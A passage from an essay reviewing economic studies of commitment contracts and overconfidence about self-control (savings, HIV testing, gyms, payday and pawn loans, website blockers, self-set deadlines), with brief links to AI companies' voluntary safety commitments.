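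Emergencies are another reason to keep a penalty small. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, builds a similar model in which bad luck sometimes makes it impossible to keep the promise, but the penalty is still due. Suppose this happens three times in ten in the example above. A woman with a β of 0.2 needs a penalty of 7.6. If she knows that, she expects to lose 2.28 on average through bad luck and gain only 1.4 from the task, so she refuses to commit. If she has the same β but believes it is 0.65, she thinks a penalty of 2.2 is enough and expects to lose only 0.66 on average through bad luck. She therefore commits, but the penalty is too small to make her do the task.

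The people most willing to sign a commitment may be the ones who misjudge what it would take to keep it. But in John's model, a well-informed person would also choose a small penalty if it were enough to make them keep the commitment, so a penalty's small size alone doesn't show that the person who chose it was overconfident.

### A savings contract in the Philippines

John tested these ideas in 2012 with 1st Valley Bank, a small rural bank in the southern Philippines. Surveyors recruited 913 people door to door, all of whom managed their household's budget and had a large expense coming up. About 94% were women. A week later, marketers visited and encouraged each of them to draw up a savings plan with a goal, a date and equal installments. A typical plan was to save 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a week's household income, over four and a half months at 150 pesos a week. Common goals were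 school fees, house repairs and Christmas gifts. The bank also offered everyone an ordinary savings account with a free 100 pesos in it.

The marketers then offered a randomly chosen half of the sample an installment account, which made the plan binding. They offered another quarter an account that restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits, and made no further offer to the rest. The installment account had these terms:

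| Part | Terms | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fixed deposit every week or two until the goal date | Client |
| Penalty | At least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, paid to charity | Client, above the bank's minimum |
| Discretion | Clients could be up to two installments behind, and paid 10 pesos to catch up on one | Bank |
| Escape clause | No penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the bank's area | Bank |

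A client who fell three installments behind was in default. The bank closed the account, took the penalty and returned whatever was left. The opening deposit had to be at least as large as the minimum penalty, so the bank could always collect that much. It could collect a higher penalty only from clients who had saved enough to cover it.

Clients signed a week before the opening deposit was due. John arranged this so that people would choose without the temptation to spend the money that day, which is sensible if the problem is present bias. Under the theory of empathy gaps it is riskier, because people underestimate temptation when they don't feel it. Of the 159 people who signed, 45 never paid the opening deposit.

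In total, 114 clients, or 27% of those offered the installment account, accepted it. By their goal dates, the group that received the offer, including those who turned it down, had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more at the bank than the control group, which had saved only 27 pesos. The account that restricted withdrawals raised savings by 148 pesos. John's 2015 draft of *When Commitment Fails* put the effect of the installment account at 585 pesos, but the final paper leaves out two people who had saved extraordinary amounts. The installment offer also increased the share of people who bought what they had been saving for, from 41% to about 53%.

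The average combines two groups with very different outcomes. Fifty-one clients (45%) made every deposit and reached their goals. The other 63 (55%) defaulted, most of them almost immediately. Thirty-five made no deposits after the opening one, and eight made only one more. Thirty-one of the 63 lost everything in their accounts to the penalty. Together, the defaulters lost 11,370 pesos, or about 180 each, roughly a day's wage.

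John estimates that the successful clients could have repaid all these penalties for 223 pesos each, about 8% of their typical savings goal. The account could therefore be worth offering even though most people who took it up lost money.

### Were the penalties too small?

Clients could set the penalty as high as they liked, and some went up to 1,200 pesos, but 80% chose the lowest amount the bank allowed. John argues that many of them underestimated how much pressure they would need. That would explain the low penalties and the quick defaults that followed. But at most about 23 clients chose more than the minimum, so at least 28 of the 51 who succeeded must have done so with the minimum penalty. It was enough for them, or they may not have needed a penalty at all.

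John used two sets of questions from the initial survey to find out whether the defaulters had misjudged themselves. In the first, people chose between money sooner and more money later. About 17% counted as present-biased, meaning they needed a bigger reward to wait a month starting today than to wait a month starting next month. In the second, people imagined winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, then said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. The difference measured how tempted they thought they would be. A present-biased person who reported little temptation was probably naive.

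The results mostly fit the theory:

- Present-biased people were less likely to take up the account the more temptation they reported.
- Among clients, present-biased people who reported no temptation chose penalties about 76 pesos lower than similar clients without present bias. The gap closed as reported temptation rose, and reversed at about 2.5 dinners.
- Clients who reported more temptation defaulted less. Each extra dinner went with a fall of 6.6 percentage points in the chance of default, whether or not the person was present-biased.
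- When the bank invited clients to order the account again, 71% of defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had succeeded.

The last result suggests that many defaulters regretted signing up, although some successful clients may have declined because they had nothing left to save for.

The evidence on penalties is weaker than the list suggests. Only 22% of the defaulters, about 14 people, counted as present-biased, and the two measures together explain only about 2% of the variation in the penalties clients chose. John thinks the questions about money missed some present-biased people. This is plausible, since more than a third of the sample always took the earlier payment, and their answers couldn't show whether they were present-biased. The theory may therefore be right about many defaulters, but these data can't show it.

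A better test would have assigned the penalties at random. The experiment randomized who received the offer but let clients choose their own penalties, so it can't show whether a defaulter who lost 150 pesos would have kept saving to avoid losing 600. Other studies of self-chosen stakes have the same problem. In a smoking study by Xavier Giné and colleagues, also in the Philippines, smokers put savings into an account and forfeited them if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Two thirds of them failed, losing an average of 277 pesos, while those who passed had saved an average of 1,080. John notes in a 2015 draft that the larger stakes may have helped people quit, or people who were going to quit anyway may have been willing to stake more.

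### Bad luck and other explanations

Many of the clients were poor, so perhaps they defaulted because they lost income or had an emergency. Clients who reported more emergencies were somewhat more likely to default, and 45% of people in the wider sample had at least one emergency within six months.

However, if emergencies had caused most of the defaults, the defaults should have been spread over the whole savings period. Instead, 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, in a season when about 1% of people had an emergency each week. The clients most prone to emergencies would drop out first, but that could explain so many early defaults only if a large share of clients had more than a 31% chance of an emergency each week, and nobody in the survey reported anything close to that. By the time a tropical storm hit the region in December, 41 of the 63 accounts were already in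 default.

Nobody used the escape clause, which is also striking. A medical emergency would have let clients withdraw all their savings without penalty, and serious illness of a wage earner in the household was one of the few events that predicted default. Perhaps the illnesses didn't qualify, or clients forgot about the clause or didn't think it was worth the trouble for 150 pesos. These clients did not abuse a generous exception, though each had little to gain by doing so.

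Clients might also have expected to earn more than they did. John had asked people to predict their income for each of the next six months and later asked what they had earned. People who opened the account had been more overoptimistic than people who declined it, which may help explain why they signed up. But clients who defaulted had been no more overoptimistic than those who succeeded, so optimism about income doesn't explain which clients defaulted.

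Conflict at home is a more serious alternative explanation for the defaults. Women with less say over household decisions were considerably more likely to default, though no less likely to open an account. They may have discovered only after signing that their families objected to setting money aside every week. If so, they also failed to predict what keeping the promise would involve, but they weren't overconfident about their own restraint. A larger penalty might still have helped by giving them a better argument for making the deposit.

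Some clients probably forgot, or found the trip to the bank a nuisance. The bank sent no reminders. People who lived further away were no more likely to default, which is evidence against the nuisance explanation but not against forgetting. The marketers earned a small commission and may have talked some people into opening an account. John points out that people had a week to change their minds, and that those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to open an account, which would be odd if the marketers had fooled them. But among those who opened one, higher scorers were also more likely to default, so understanding the contract doesn't seem to have protected them.

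John's experiment is therefore good evidence that many people misjudged what they were signing, and weaker evidence that they misjudged their own self-control. It supports premise 2 more strongly than the abstinence study does, because the clients had real money at stake and opportunities to fail. But John didn't compare calm people with tempted ones, so the results bear on partial naivete but don't show whether being calm causes it.

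### Having someone else set the penalty

If people choose penalties that are too small, perhaps someone else should choose for them. *Self-Control at Work*, by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, describes an encouraging case, a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India. J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* puts the number of workers at 102. They could choose a contract that paid them less than usual if they missed a target and no more than usual if they met it. Kaur and colleagues found that workers chose such contracts 36% of the time, although someone who trusted their future self would have no reason to. Using the contracts raised output as much as an 18% increase in pay per item would.

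Workers picked their own targets, but the penalty for missing one was fixed at half the day's earnings. In John's review of commitment studies, workers who took these contracts met their targets 97.4% of the time, while in many of the other studies fewer than half of the people followed through. John attributes the difference to the large fixed penalty and the workers' cautious choice of targets. In Nordgren's thesis, by contrast, calm people had bold targets and small penalties.

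The comparison is suggestive at best, because the data-entry workers were doing a familiar job and could see their results every evening and choose differently the next time, while the savers in the Philippines had one attempt at something most had never tried. A worker can also meet nearly every target by choosing easy ones, so the increase in output is better evidence that the contracts helped than how often workers met their targets.

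*Should Individuals Choose Their Own Incentives?* tests the value of choosing more directly. The researchers randomly assigned some people to one of two incentive schemes for daily meditation and let others choose between the two. Those who could choose completed significantly fewer sessions. This seems to support having someone else decide, but not for the reason Heidhues and Kőszegi give. The researchers found that people had not chosen badly, and concluded that the act of choosing may itself have been discouraging. If so, a person might do better with a penalty set by someone else, even if it is the one they would have picked.

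An outsider may also see a person's weakness more clearly than the person does. In a classroom survey reported in *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016), students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but significantly more accurate about their classmates. The published version also reports an online experiment in which people did tedious work. Their actual β was an estimated 0.82, but they believed that other people's was 0.87 and their own was 1.03, so they expected no present bias in themselves.

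Even 0.87 is slightly too high, and in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model slight overestimates are the dangerous ones. Suppose a task costs 10 now and brings 11 later. A person with a β of 0.82 needs a penalty of 0.98 to do it. Left alone, they would set no penalty, skip the task and lose nothing. A friend who believes the person's β is 0.87 and sets the smallest penalty that should work will choose 0.43, so the person will skip the task and lose 0.43. The friend's advantage may come less from a better estimate than from having no reason to keep the penalty so small, because somebody else will pay it.

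In John's model, a minimum penalty imposed from outside carries the same risk. A minimum helps partly naive people if it is high enough to make them keep their promise, or high enough to stop them from making it. A minimum that raises their penalty without doing either only increases what they lose when they fail. In the earlier example, with a minimum of 3, every woman who signed up would do the task. With a minimum of 1, the woman who expected a β of 0.8 would still skip it, and would lose 1 instead of 0.4. The bank's minimum of 150 pesos may have had this effect on some clients.

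Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents*, study governments that restrict early withdrawals from retirement savings. In their theory, people who understand their own present bias are happier with tighter restrictions, but those who only partly understand it may not be.

High penalties also deter people from signing up. John expects that if the bank offered only accounts with high penalties, it would lose clients who needed them but didn't realize it, as well as clients for whom a small penalty was enough. A government can avoid this by making saving compulsory, but it then has to know what people need better than they do. When promises are voluntary, as many in frontier safety frameworks are, a stiff penalty imposed from outside could lead companies to promise less.

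## Clinic, gym and loan studies of how well people know their own weakness

The savers in John's study were trying something new to most of them, so their mistakes don't show how common overconfidence is or whether it lasts. Studies of clinics, gyms and lenders are better suited to those questions because they follow people through more ordinary decisions. Some also compare what people predicted with what happened.

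### A deposit on an HIV test

In 2019, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues recruited 1,232 men at bars and nightclubs in Zomba, a city in Malawi where about 13% of people have HIV. Testing there is free and rarely involves a wait. They report in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2024) that 94% of the men said they were willing to get tested in the future. In the control group, 11% got tested during the roughly three-month study.

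Every man earned 2,000 kwacha of phone credit (about $2.76) for taking part, plus a voucher for another 500 that he could redeem at any testing clinic. The deposit contract let him move 1,000 kwacha, about half a day's income, from the credit to the voucher. He then got 1,000 immediately and 1,500 at the clinic, and lost the deposit if he never went. Interviewers compared the deposit to collateral for a loan and described it as a way to overcome self-control problems. They asked all the men whether they wanted the contract, including those who would not get it, and nobody could back out afterwards.

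The researchers offered some of the men a free appointment instead. These men chose a clinic, a day and a time, and got a reminder call two days before. They lost nothing if they didn't show up. Another group got both offers.

About 51% of the men wanted the deposit contract. Of those who got it, 41% went to a clinic and the other 59% lost their money. The contract required only a visit, so some of the 41% never took the test. The contract raised testing by 8 percentage points and the appointment raised it by 16. Offering both raised it by 18 points, not significantly more than the appointment alone.

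Derksen and colleagues conclude that many of the men were only partly aware of their self-control problems. They knew they needed help but expected too much from the deposit. That is plausible, but losing a deposit doesn't prove that someone misjudged himself. Among men who wanted the contract, it raised testing by about 12 percentage points. In the group that got the contract without an appointment, 64% lost the $1.38 stake, an average loss of 88 cents per man. A man who knew these odds should still have signed if a test was worth more than about $7.40 to him, or two to three days' income. A test could easily be worth that much to a man at high risk of HIV.

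Some of the men may have forgotten, since the deposit contract came without a reminder call. Others may have been afraid of the result. In the group with only the deposit contract, 9% of the men went to a clinic, collected their money and left without a test, compared with 5% in the control group. Forgetting and fear can both keep someone from carrying out a plan, but a person who fails to foresee them isn't necessarily overrating his restraint.

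The trial also has some evidence that the men knew themselves fairly well, since those who asked for a commitment seem to have been the ones who needed help following through. An appointment alone raised testing by nearly 20 points among men who had wanted the deposit contract but didn't get it. That was more than twice its effect on men who hadn't wanted the contract, although the difference is only significant at the 10% level.

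### Paying for visits that never happen

People choosing a gym contract have to predict how often they will go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used about three years of records on 7,752 members of three New England clubs. At two of the clubs, the full monthly fee was between $70 and $85, and a ten-visit pass cost $100. The monthly contract was therefore cheaper only for someone who went at least seven to nine times a month, depending on the fee.

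Gym members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went to the gym 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have spent less by paying per visit. The average member without a subsidy paid the club about $1,400 over the whole membership, about $600 more than paying per visit would have cost.

Gym users predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month, but the actual average was 4.17. The monthly contract is the right choice for someone who goes 9.5 times, so members may have calculated correctly from a wrong forecast.

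They also seem to have been too optimistic about quitting. The monthly contract costs more than the annual one because members can cancel at any time, but it renews automatically until they do. The annual contract expires unless the member signs up again. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Those who cancelled waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, which cost anyone paying $70 a month at least $160.

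DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several other explanations:

- People who know they are lazy might choose a flat fee on purpose, because each visit is then free. This could explain the overpayment, but not the inflated forecasts or the late cancellations.
- People might forget to cancel, but forgetting doesn't explain why they chose the wrong contract in the first place.
- Sales staff might have pushed the monthly contract. This fits most of the evidence, though again not the forecasts.

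Overconfidence best explains the gym records, but members may be overconfident about something other than self-control. A member who expects to be less busy next month will make the same mistakes as one who expects to have more willpower, and researchers can't distinguish the two from the records.

### What signing up does and doesn't prove

Economists often treat a person's willingness to accept a commitment as a sign of self-knowledge, because someone who trusted their future self would see no point in a penalty. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered some contracts that penalized people for going too little and others that penalized them for going too much. Neither kind could earn them money.

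About half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more also accepted one to go less. People who tend to skip workouts have a reason to accept the first, and people who exercise too much have a reason to accept the second, but it is hard to see why anyone would need both. Some people were probably unsure what the contracts were worth to them and guessed. Others may have liked the idea of a challenge or wanted to please the researchers.

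People who accepted contracts were also not much more likely to show present bias, or to believe that they had it. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, demand for the contracts fell. This suggests that awareness was not the main reason for signing. The information may have convinced people that they would fail and pay the penalty. As in John's model, overconfident people may be the most willing to sign.

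*Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* reports an experiment in which smokers and non-smokers could commit to a later payment. Smokers gave less weight than non-smokers to the risk that they would change their minds. But smokers committed in 37% of cases and non-smokers in 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting commitments would therefore have made the two groups look equally self-aware.

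The same experiment measured self-knowledge more directly. After each choice between money sooner and more money later, people rated how confident they were of having chosen well. Smokers' ratings were a poorer guide than non-smokers' to how clearly they preferred one option. Smokers also overstated what later payments were worth to them by an average of 1.1 euros on a five-euro scale, compared with 0.3 euros for non-smokers. The samples are small (37 smokers and 38 non-smokers), and the study can't show whether poor self-knowledge leads people to smoke or the other way round.

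Some of the 51% of men in Malawi who wanted a deposit contract may also have said yes without much thought. But an appointment helped them more than it helped the men who said no, so their answers can't have been entirely random.

Turning down a commitment isn't good evidence of overconfidence either. In John's model, the risk of bad luck can discourage people who know they are weak from committing. A better test is to ask people to predict their own behavior and compare the prediction with what they do.

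### Payday borrowers who saw it coming

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, did this with customers of a large payday lender in Indiana. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, and they typically cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391% a year. Many borrowers take out another loan as soon as they repay the last, and critics say they fall into this cycle because they don't anticipate it.

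In early 2019, 1,205 borrowers gave usable answers to a survey in a payday lender's stores. On average, they put their chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks at 70%. The researchers then checked a state database that covers every payday lender and found that 74% of the control group had borrowed again in that time.

This is the main evidence against the idea that everyone overrates their future restraint. The sample was much larger than in Nordgren's experiments, and the stakes were high. Experts didn't expect the result. Before releasing the paper, the researchers told 103 economists, regulators and other specialists that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, and asked them to guess what the borrowers had predicted. The average guess was 40%.

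Experience seems to explain much of the borrowers' accuracy. Those who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The rest were about right on average. The researchers didn't follow the same people as they gained experience, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But in their model, people who understand themselves borrow less often, so frequent borrowers should be less accurate. Because they were more accurate instead, learning is the most likely explanation.

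People who accurately predicted their borrowing still borrowed. Experienced borrowers had a smaller gap between forecast and behavior mostly because they predicted more borrowing, rather than because they borrowed less. Many borrowers also wanted to change. When asked whether they would like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, 54% said "very much" and 10% said "not at all".

Allcott and colleagues also tested this wish with money, by asking what people would accept in place of a promise of $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. On average, people thought that this promise would cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. Someone with no self-control problem should then value it at about $40:

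1. In 30% of cases they would have avoided borrowing anyway, so they get $100 for nothing. This is worth $30.
2. In another 20% of cases the $100 persuades them to give up a loan they would otherwise have wanted. Giving it up costs them somewhere between nothing and $100, so they gain about $50 on average. This is worth $10.
3. In the other 50% of cases they borrow and get nothing.

The borrowers valued the promise at $52. They disliked risk, valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42, so one would have expected them to value the promise at less than $40. The extra $12 or more is what they would pay for the push to borrow less. The researchers estimate from these answers that borrowers had an average β between 0.74 and 0.83 and believed it to be between 0.76 and 0.87, which means they had substantial present bias and knew about nearly all of it.

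The average could be accurate even if some borrowers were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The researchers argue that few borrowers can have been very naive, but their argument depends on the assumption that nobody overestimates their own present bias. The sample included only 1,205 of the 13,191 people who borrowed on survey days, although those 1,205 had similar incomes and loans to the rest.

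The borrowers did much worse at predicting how they would respond to the $100 promise. They expected it to reduce their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual reduction was about 4. Of the people given the offer, 70% borrowed again, compared with an average forecast of 50%. Experienced borrowers predicted their response no better than beginners did. People may have underestimated how badly they would need money, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They may also have forgotten about the offer. Recipients claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards sent at the end, compared with 76% of the $10 cards sent the day after the survey.

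Allcott and colleagues attribute this error to the unusual incentive and exclude it from their estimates of naivete, which is reasonable in a study of payday lending because nobody normally offers such payments. For the study of commitments, though, the error may be more important than those estimates, because a new commitment is usually unfamiliar too. The borrowers knew how they behaved in normal conditions but still badly overestimated the effect of a new incentive. An AI company that promises to stop at a capability it has never reached is in a similar position, although it has staff whose job is to remember the promise.

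### Pawnshop borrowers who did not

Pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City appear to know themselves much less well. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with about 4,500 customers at six branches of one lender. Borrowers hand over gold and receive a three-month loan of about 70% of its value, at 7% interest a month. There are no scheduled payments, but anyone who hasn't repaid by the end loses the gold and whatever they have paid so far. On average, customers put their chance of getting the gold back at 92%, but 44% of loans under the standard contract ended in default.

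The researchers randomly assigned some customers to a stricter contract with three monthly installments and a late fee of 2% of the installment, or roughly 8 pesos on a loan of 1,000 pesos. The stricter contract cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and borrowers' costs by 19%. A third group could choose between the two contracts, and only 11% took the stricter one.

Comparing the three groups shows whether the people who would benefit from the strict contract chose it. The group with a choice differs from the standard group only because 11% of its members took the strict contract, so any difference in results comes from them. Comparing it with the strict group shows the contract's effect on the 89% who turned it down. The strict contract would have saved those people money too, an average of 192 pesos each, and the researchers found no sign that those who chose it gained more. Impatience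 could explain the refusals only if people had discount rates above 1,000%.

The likely explanation is that people who are 92% sure of repaying see no need for a contract to help them do it. But the survey's measures of overconfidence and present bias didn't predict who chose the strict contract, and DiTraglia and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism definitively. Some customers may also have given the answer they hoped was true.

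In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a penalty that is too small only does harm. But a tiny fee worked here, probably because it turned one distant deadline into three and reminded people to pay. The appointments in Malawi, which had no penalty, may have worked for the same reason.

Payday borrowers wanted an incentive that did little for them, and pawnshop borrowers refused a contract that would have helped, so what people ask for is a poor guide to what works. It is less clear why payday borrowers made good forecasts and pawnshop borrowers didn't. Inexperience is probably not the whole answer, because the pawn lender had made more than four million loans to about a million clients in three years, so many of its customers must have pawned things before. Payday borrowers were predicting something they did every few weeks, while pawnshop customers were predicting whether they would lose their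 own jewelry, and someone who has lost a ring before can blame an unusually bad month.

### How a commitment can prevent learning

If people learn from their mistakes, overconfidence should fade. In *Learning Self-Control*, Ali (2011) uses a model to study when this happens. Each person in the model has a "Planner", who thinks about the long run, and a "Doer", who acts on the spot and may give in to temptation. The Planner decides how much freedom to give the Doer, but doesn't know how weak the Doer is and can only find out by watching.

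In Ali's example, the Planner books a table either at a restaurant that serves only fish or at one that also serves steak. Fish is usually the better choice because it is healthier, but on some days steak is worth it. The Planner learns something from the Doer's order only at the second restaurant, where the Doer has a choice.

A made-up example based on the same model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a morning swim brings 0.8 units of health, and the effort it takes varies randomly each day between 0 and 1. Swimming is worthwhile when the effort is below 0.8, which is on 80% of days. People can decide each morning or commit to swimming every day, even when it isn't worth it.

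| Swimmer | Days they swim | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who commits | 100% | 0.300 |
| Strong self-control, no commitment | 72% | 0.317 |
| Weak self-control, no commitment | 40% | 0.240 |

Strong swimmers should stay free and weak ones should commit. Suppose a strong swimmer starts out 90% sure of being strong, remembers missing a swim but not how hard it would have been that day, and cares only about the day ahead. Staying free looks better as long as they are at least 78% sure. One missed swim lowers their confidence to 81%, and a second lowers it to 66%, so they commit. They then swim every day, but a weak person under the same commitment would too, so they never discover that they didn't need it. About 8% of strong swimmers would miss the first two swims and commit by mistake. More patient people would put some value on learning about themselves and give themselves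 more chances, but Ali shows that some would still make this mistake.

Experience corrects the opposite mistake, overestimating self-control. A swimmer who wrongly believes their self-control is strong makes no commitment, misses 60% of their swims and eventually notices. In Ali's model, people can therefore go on underestimating their self-control in the long run, but not overestimating it. This conflicts with the view that restraint bias is permanent, but fits the evidence on payday borrowers, whose errors were concentrated among beginners.

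The model allows for long-lasting overconfidence. Ali points out that people may start optimistic and learn slowly, especially in a new setting where they have to work out both how tempting something is and how good it is for them. The proof also assumes that people treat each failure as evidence about themselves. A gym member who blames every missed month on work won't learn much. Neither will someone who can't remember what a craving felt like, if Loewenstein is right about memory. Learning also takes many attempts, but John's savers had only one, and a company may reach a dangerous capability only once.

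Commitments that leave some choice are better for learning. If our swimmer agreed to pay a friend for each missed swim, the swimmer would still decide every morning whether to go and could see how often they gave in. Ali gives the example of putting some money into savings that are hard to withdraw. This guarantees a minimum but leaves people free to spend the rest, so they can still see how much they overspend. In Ali's model, people eventually save as if they had known their weakness from the start.

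### When experience corrects forecasts

The evidence that feedback helps comes mostly from settings where it is quick and hard to explain away. Allcott and colleagues cite two experiments in which people got clear feedback and came to understand themselves better over time. One is by Kaur and colleagues, who studied data-entry workers, and the other is by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann.

Other people's experience may also help. In a 2011 study by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, first-time payday borrowers borrowed less after learning about the fees and how likely they were to borrow again. This is what one would expect if beginners underestimate their future borrowing by 20 points. But the information about fees could have had the same effect on people who knew their own habits well.

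Experience alone is not enough to teach people their own weakness. The men in Malawi reported having taken an average of five HIV tests each, yet most of those who signed the deposit contract lost their money. They knew what a test was like, but probably had little experience of staking money on getting one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowers learn well because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and the chances to learn are frequent, whereas gym members have plenty of chances but less at stake. The pawnshop study doesn't fit this explanation easily, since losing one's gold is a high stake and an obvious failure.

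Premise 1 of the argument about AI policies should therefore be narrower. Calm people don't always overrate their ability to resist later pressure, and those who have faced the same pressure many times can judge their ability accurately. The premise is more plausible for people facing something new, including a commitment they have never had to keep.

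## Deadlines and website blockers that users can loosen

The savers in the Philippines and the men in Malawi could not change their contracts after signing, but many commitments are looser. A dieter can suspend a diet at any meal, and a company can rewrite its own policies. Overconfidence is a particular problem when people have this much discretion, because someone who expects to be strict tomorrow has little reason to be strict today.

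### Drifting toward no restrictions

Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Users pick the sites, and HabitLab intervenes when they visit. An easy intervention might show a timer, a medium one might hide the news feed until the user asks for it, and a hard one might close the tab when time runs out. Most of the interventions are nudges rather than real blocks, but the harder ones shortened visits more. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

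When they installed HabitLab, 8,372 users chose how strict it should be. They chose "easy" most often and "no intervention" least often. As users visited the sites they had selected, HabitLab repeatedly prompted them to choose the strictness for that visit. Kovacs and colleagues analyzed the 1,240 users who responded at least 200 times. Most wanted some intervention at first, and many tried different levels, but by the 200th choice 73% were choosing none. This figure excludes anyone who removed HabitLab before making 200 choices, so it describes unusually persistent users.

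In a later study, 644 users also chose whether HabitLab should ask them again at the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. Their current setting stayed in force until then. The most common combination was no intervention now and another question at the next visit. This is odd, because users who wanted no interventions could have avoided the question for a week, and those who wanted to be strict could have locked in a hard setting for as long. In the first study, users who had got into the habit of choosing no intervention only occasionally chose anything else. Even if HabitLab had asked just once a week, guessing that users would repeat their last answer would have been right 92.8% of the time.

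Kovacs and colleagues think that these users expected to return to stricter settings soon, and that choosing to be asked again let them feel they hadn't given up. This is plausible, but nobody asked the users what they expected. Answering the question took a median of 1.55 seconds, so even someone who saw only a small chance of wanting help next time could sensibly choose to be asked again. Some users may have liked the question as a reminder, although it did not change how long they stayed on the site.

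Users may also have loosened their settings for reasons other than weak self-control. Someone who installed HabitLab to get through a busy month may not have needed it afterwards, and some interventions may have stopped working once people got used to them. The study is strong evidence that people loosen their own rules, but weaker evidence that they wrongly expect to tighten them again.

### Why each exception looks harmless

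Suppose someone visits Facebook ten times a day. Going by the medians, they lose about 64 seconds per visit if they turn off a hard intervention. If they expect to turn it back on next time, they expect to lose only about a minute, but if they make the same choice at every visit for a year, they lose about 65 hours.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses an example adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin to show how this expectation affects a decision. Suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday (the numbers are made up). The writer's β is 0.5, so future effort counts half as much as immediate effort.

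1. On Thursday, writing the report now costs 1 and writing it on Friday seems to cost 0.75. A naive writer waits.
2. On Friday, writing it now costs 1.5 and writing it on Saturday seems to cost 1.125. The writer waits again, and ends up spending 2.25.

A sophisticated writer with the same β knows on Thursday that putting the work off until Friday would lead to putting it off until Saturday. On Thursday, Saturday's effort feels like 1.125, compared with 1 for Thursday's, so this writer finishes on Thursday. Both writers are equally tempted, but only the naive one expects the delay to last a single day.

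If the writer could keep waiting for ten days, with the effort growing by half each day, a naive writer would end up doing about 58 times as much work as necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person never does more than 1/β times the minimum work, which is twice the minimum in this example. People who overestimate their own present bias have a similar limit, but those who underestimate it can do as badly as someone fully naive. These are worst cases, and when the aim is to collect rewards rather than minimize effort, sophisticated people can do far worse than naive ones, because someone who expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now.

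Knowing their own weakness would probably help a HabitLab user less than it helps the writer, because skipping the intervention today doesn't make tomorrow's visit any worse. Even a self-aware user would still be tempted at every visit, and would do better to remove the choice in a calm moment, for example by choosing a setting they can't loosen for a week.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

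*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was for two decades the best-known evidence that people use this kind of discretion badly, but it is no longer reliable. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

Ariely and Wertenbroch's classroom study involved 99 professionals taking a course at MIT in two sections. Each person had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start, couldn't change them later, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They gained nothing by choosing early dates, but only 27% put all three papers on the last day. The researchers reported that grades averaged about 89 with imposed deadlines and 86 with self-set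 ones, and that students who spaced out their own deadlines did about as well as those with imposed ones.

In the proofreading study, 60 students had three weeks to find 100 planted errors in each of three meaningless texts. They earned 10 cents per error and lost $1 for each day they were late. Supposedly, students with weekly deadlines found an average of 136 errors, those with one final deadline found 71, and those who set their own deadlines fell in between.

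Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, examined data files that Ariely's email account had sent to another researcher in 2006. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they show that 18 of the 20 people with one final deadline matched another participant exactly in the number of errors they found in each of the three texts. The gap between the weekly-deadline and final-deadline groups was 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the difference in height between men and women.

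*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) describes a different problem in the classroom data. A simple formula reproduced every final grade in the section with imposed deadlines, but failed for 13 of the 49 grades that could be checked in the section where students set their own. Twelve of the 13 recorded grades that didn't match the formula differed in the direction that favored the claim that spacing out deadlines helps. When the formula is applied to everyone, students who spaced out their own deadlines did significantly worse than those with imposed ones.

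The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with the data from both studies. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, accepts that much or all of it is false. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledges serious anomalies and writes that the surviving records aren't enough to answer the questions about them.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. The type of deadline made no significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they submitted their work or how much they earned. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. With about 40 people in each group, the later experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit.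 Only 52 of the 124 people submitted all three texts.

The original paper's finding that people want deadlines did hold up. About nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the final date. But these studies provide no good evidence that people would do better if someone else chose the dates.

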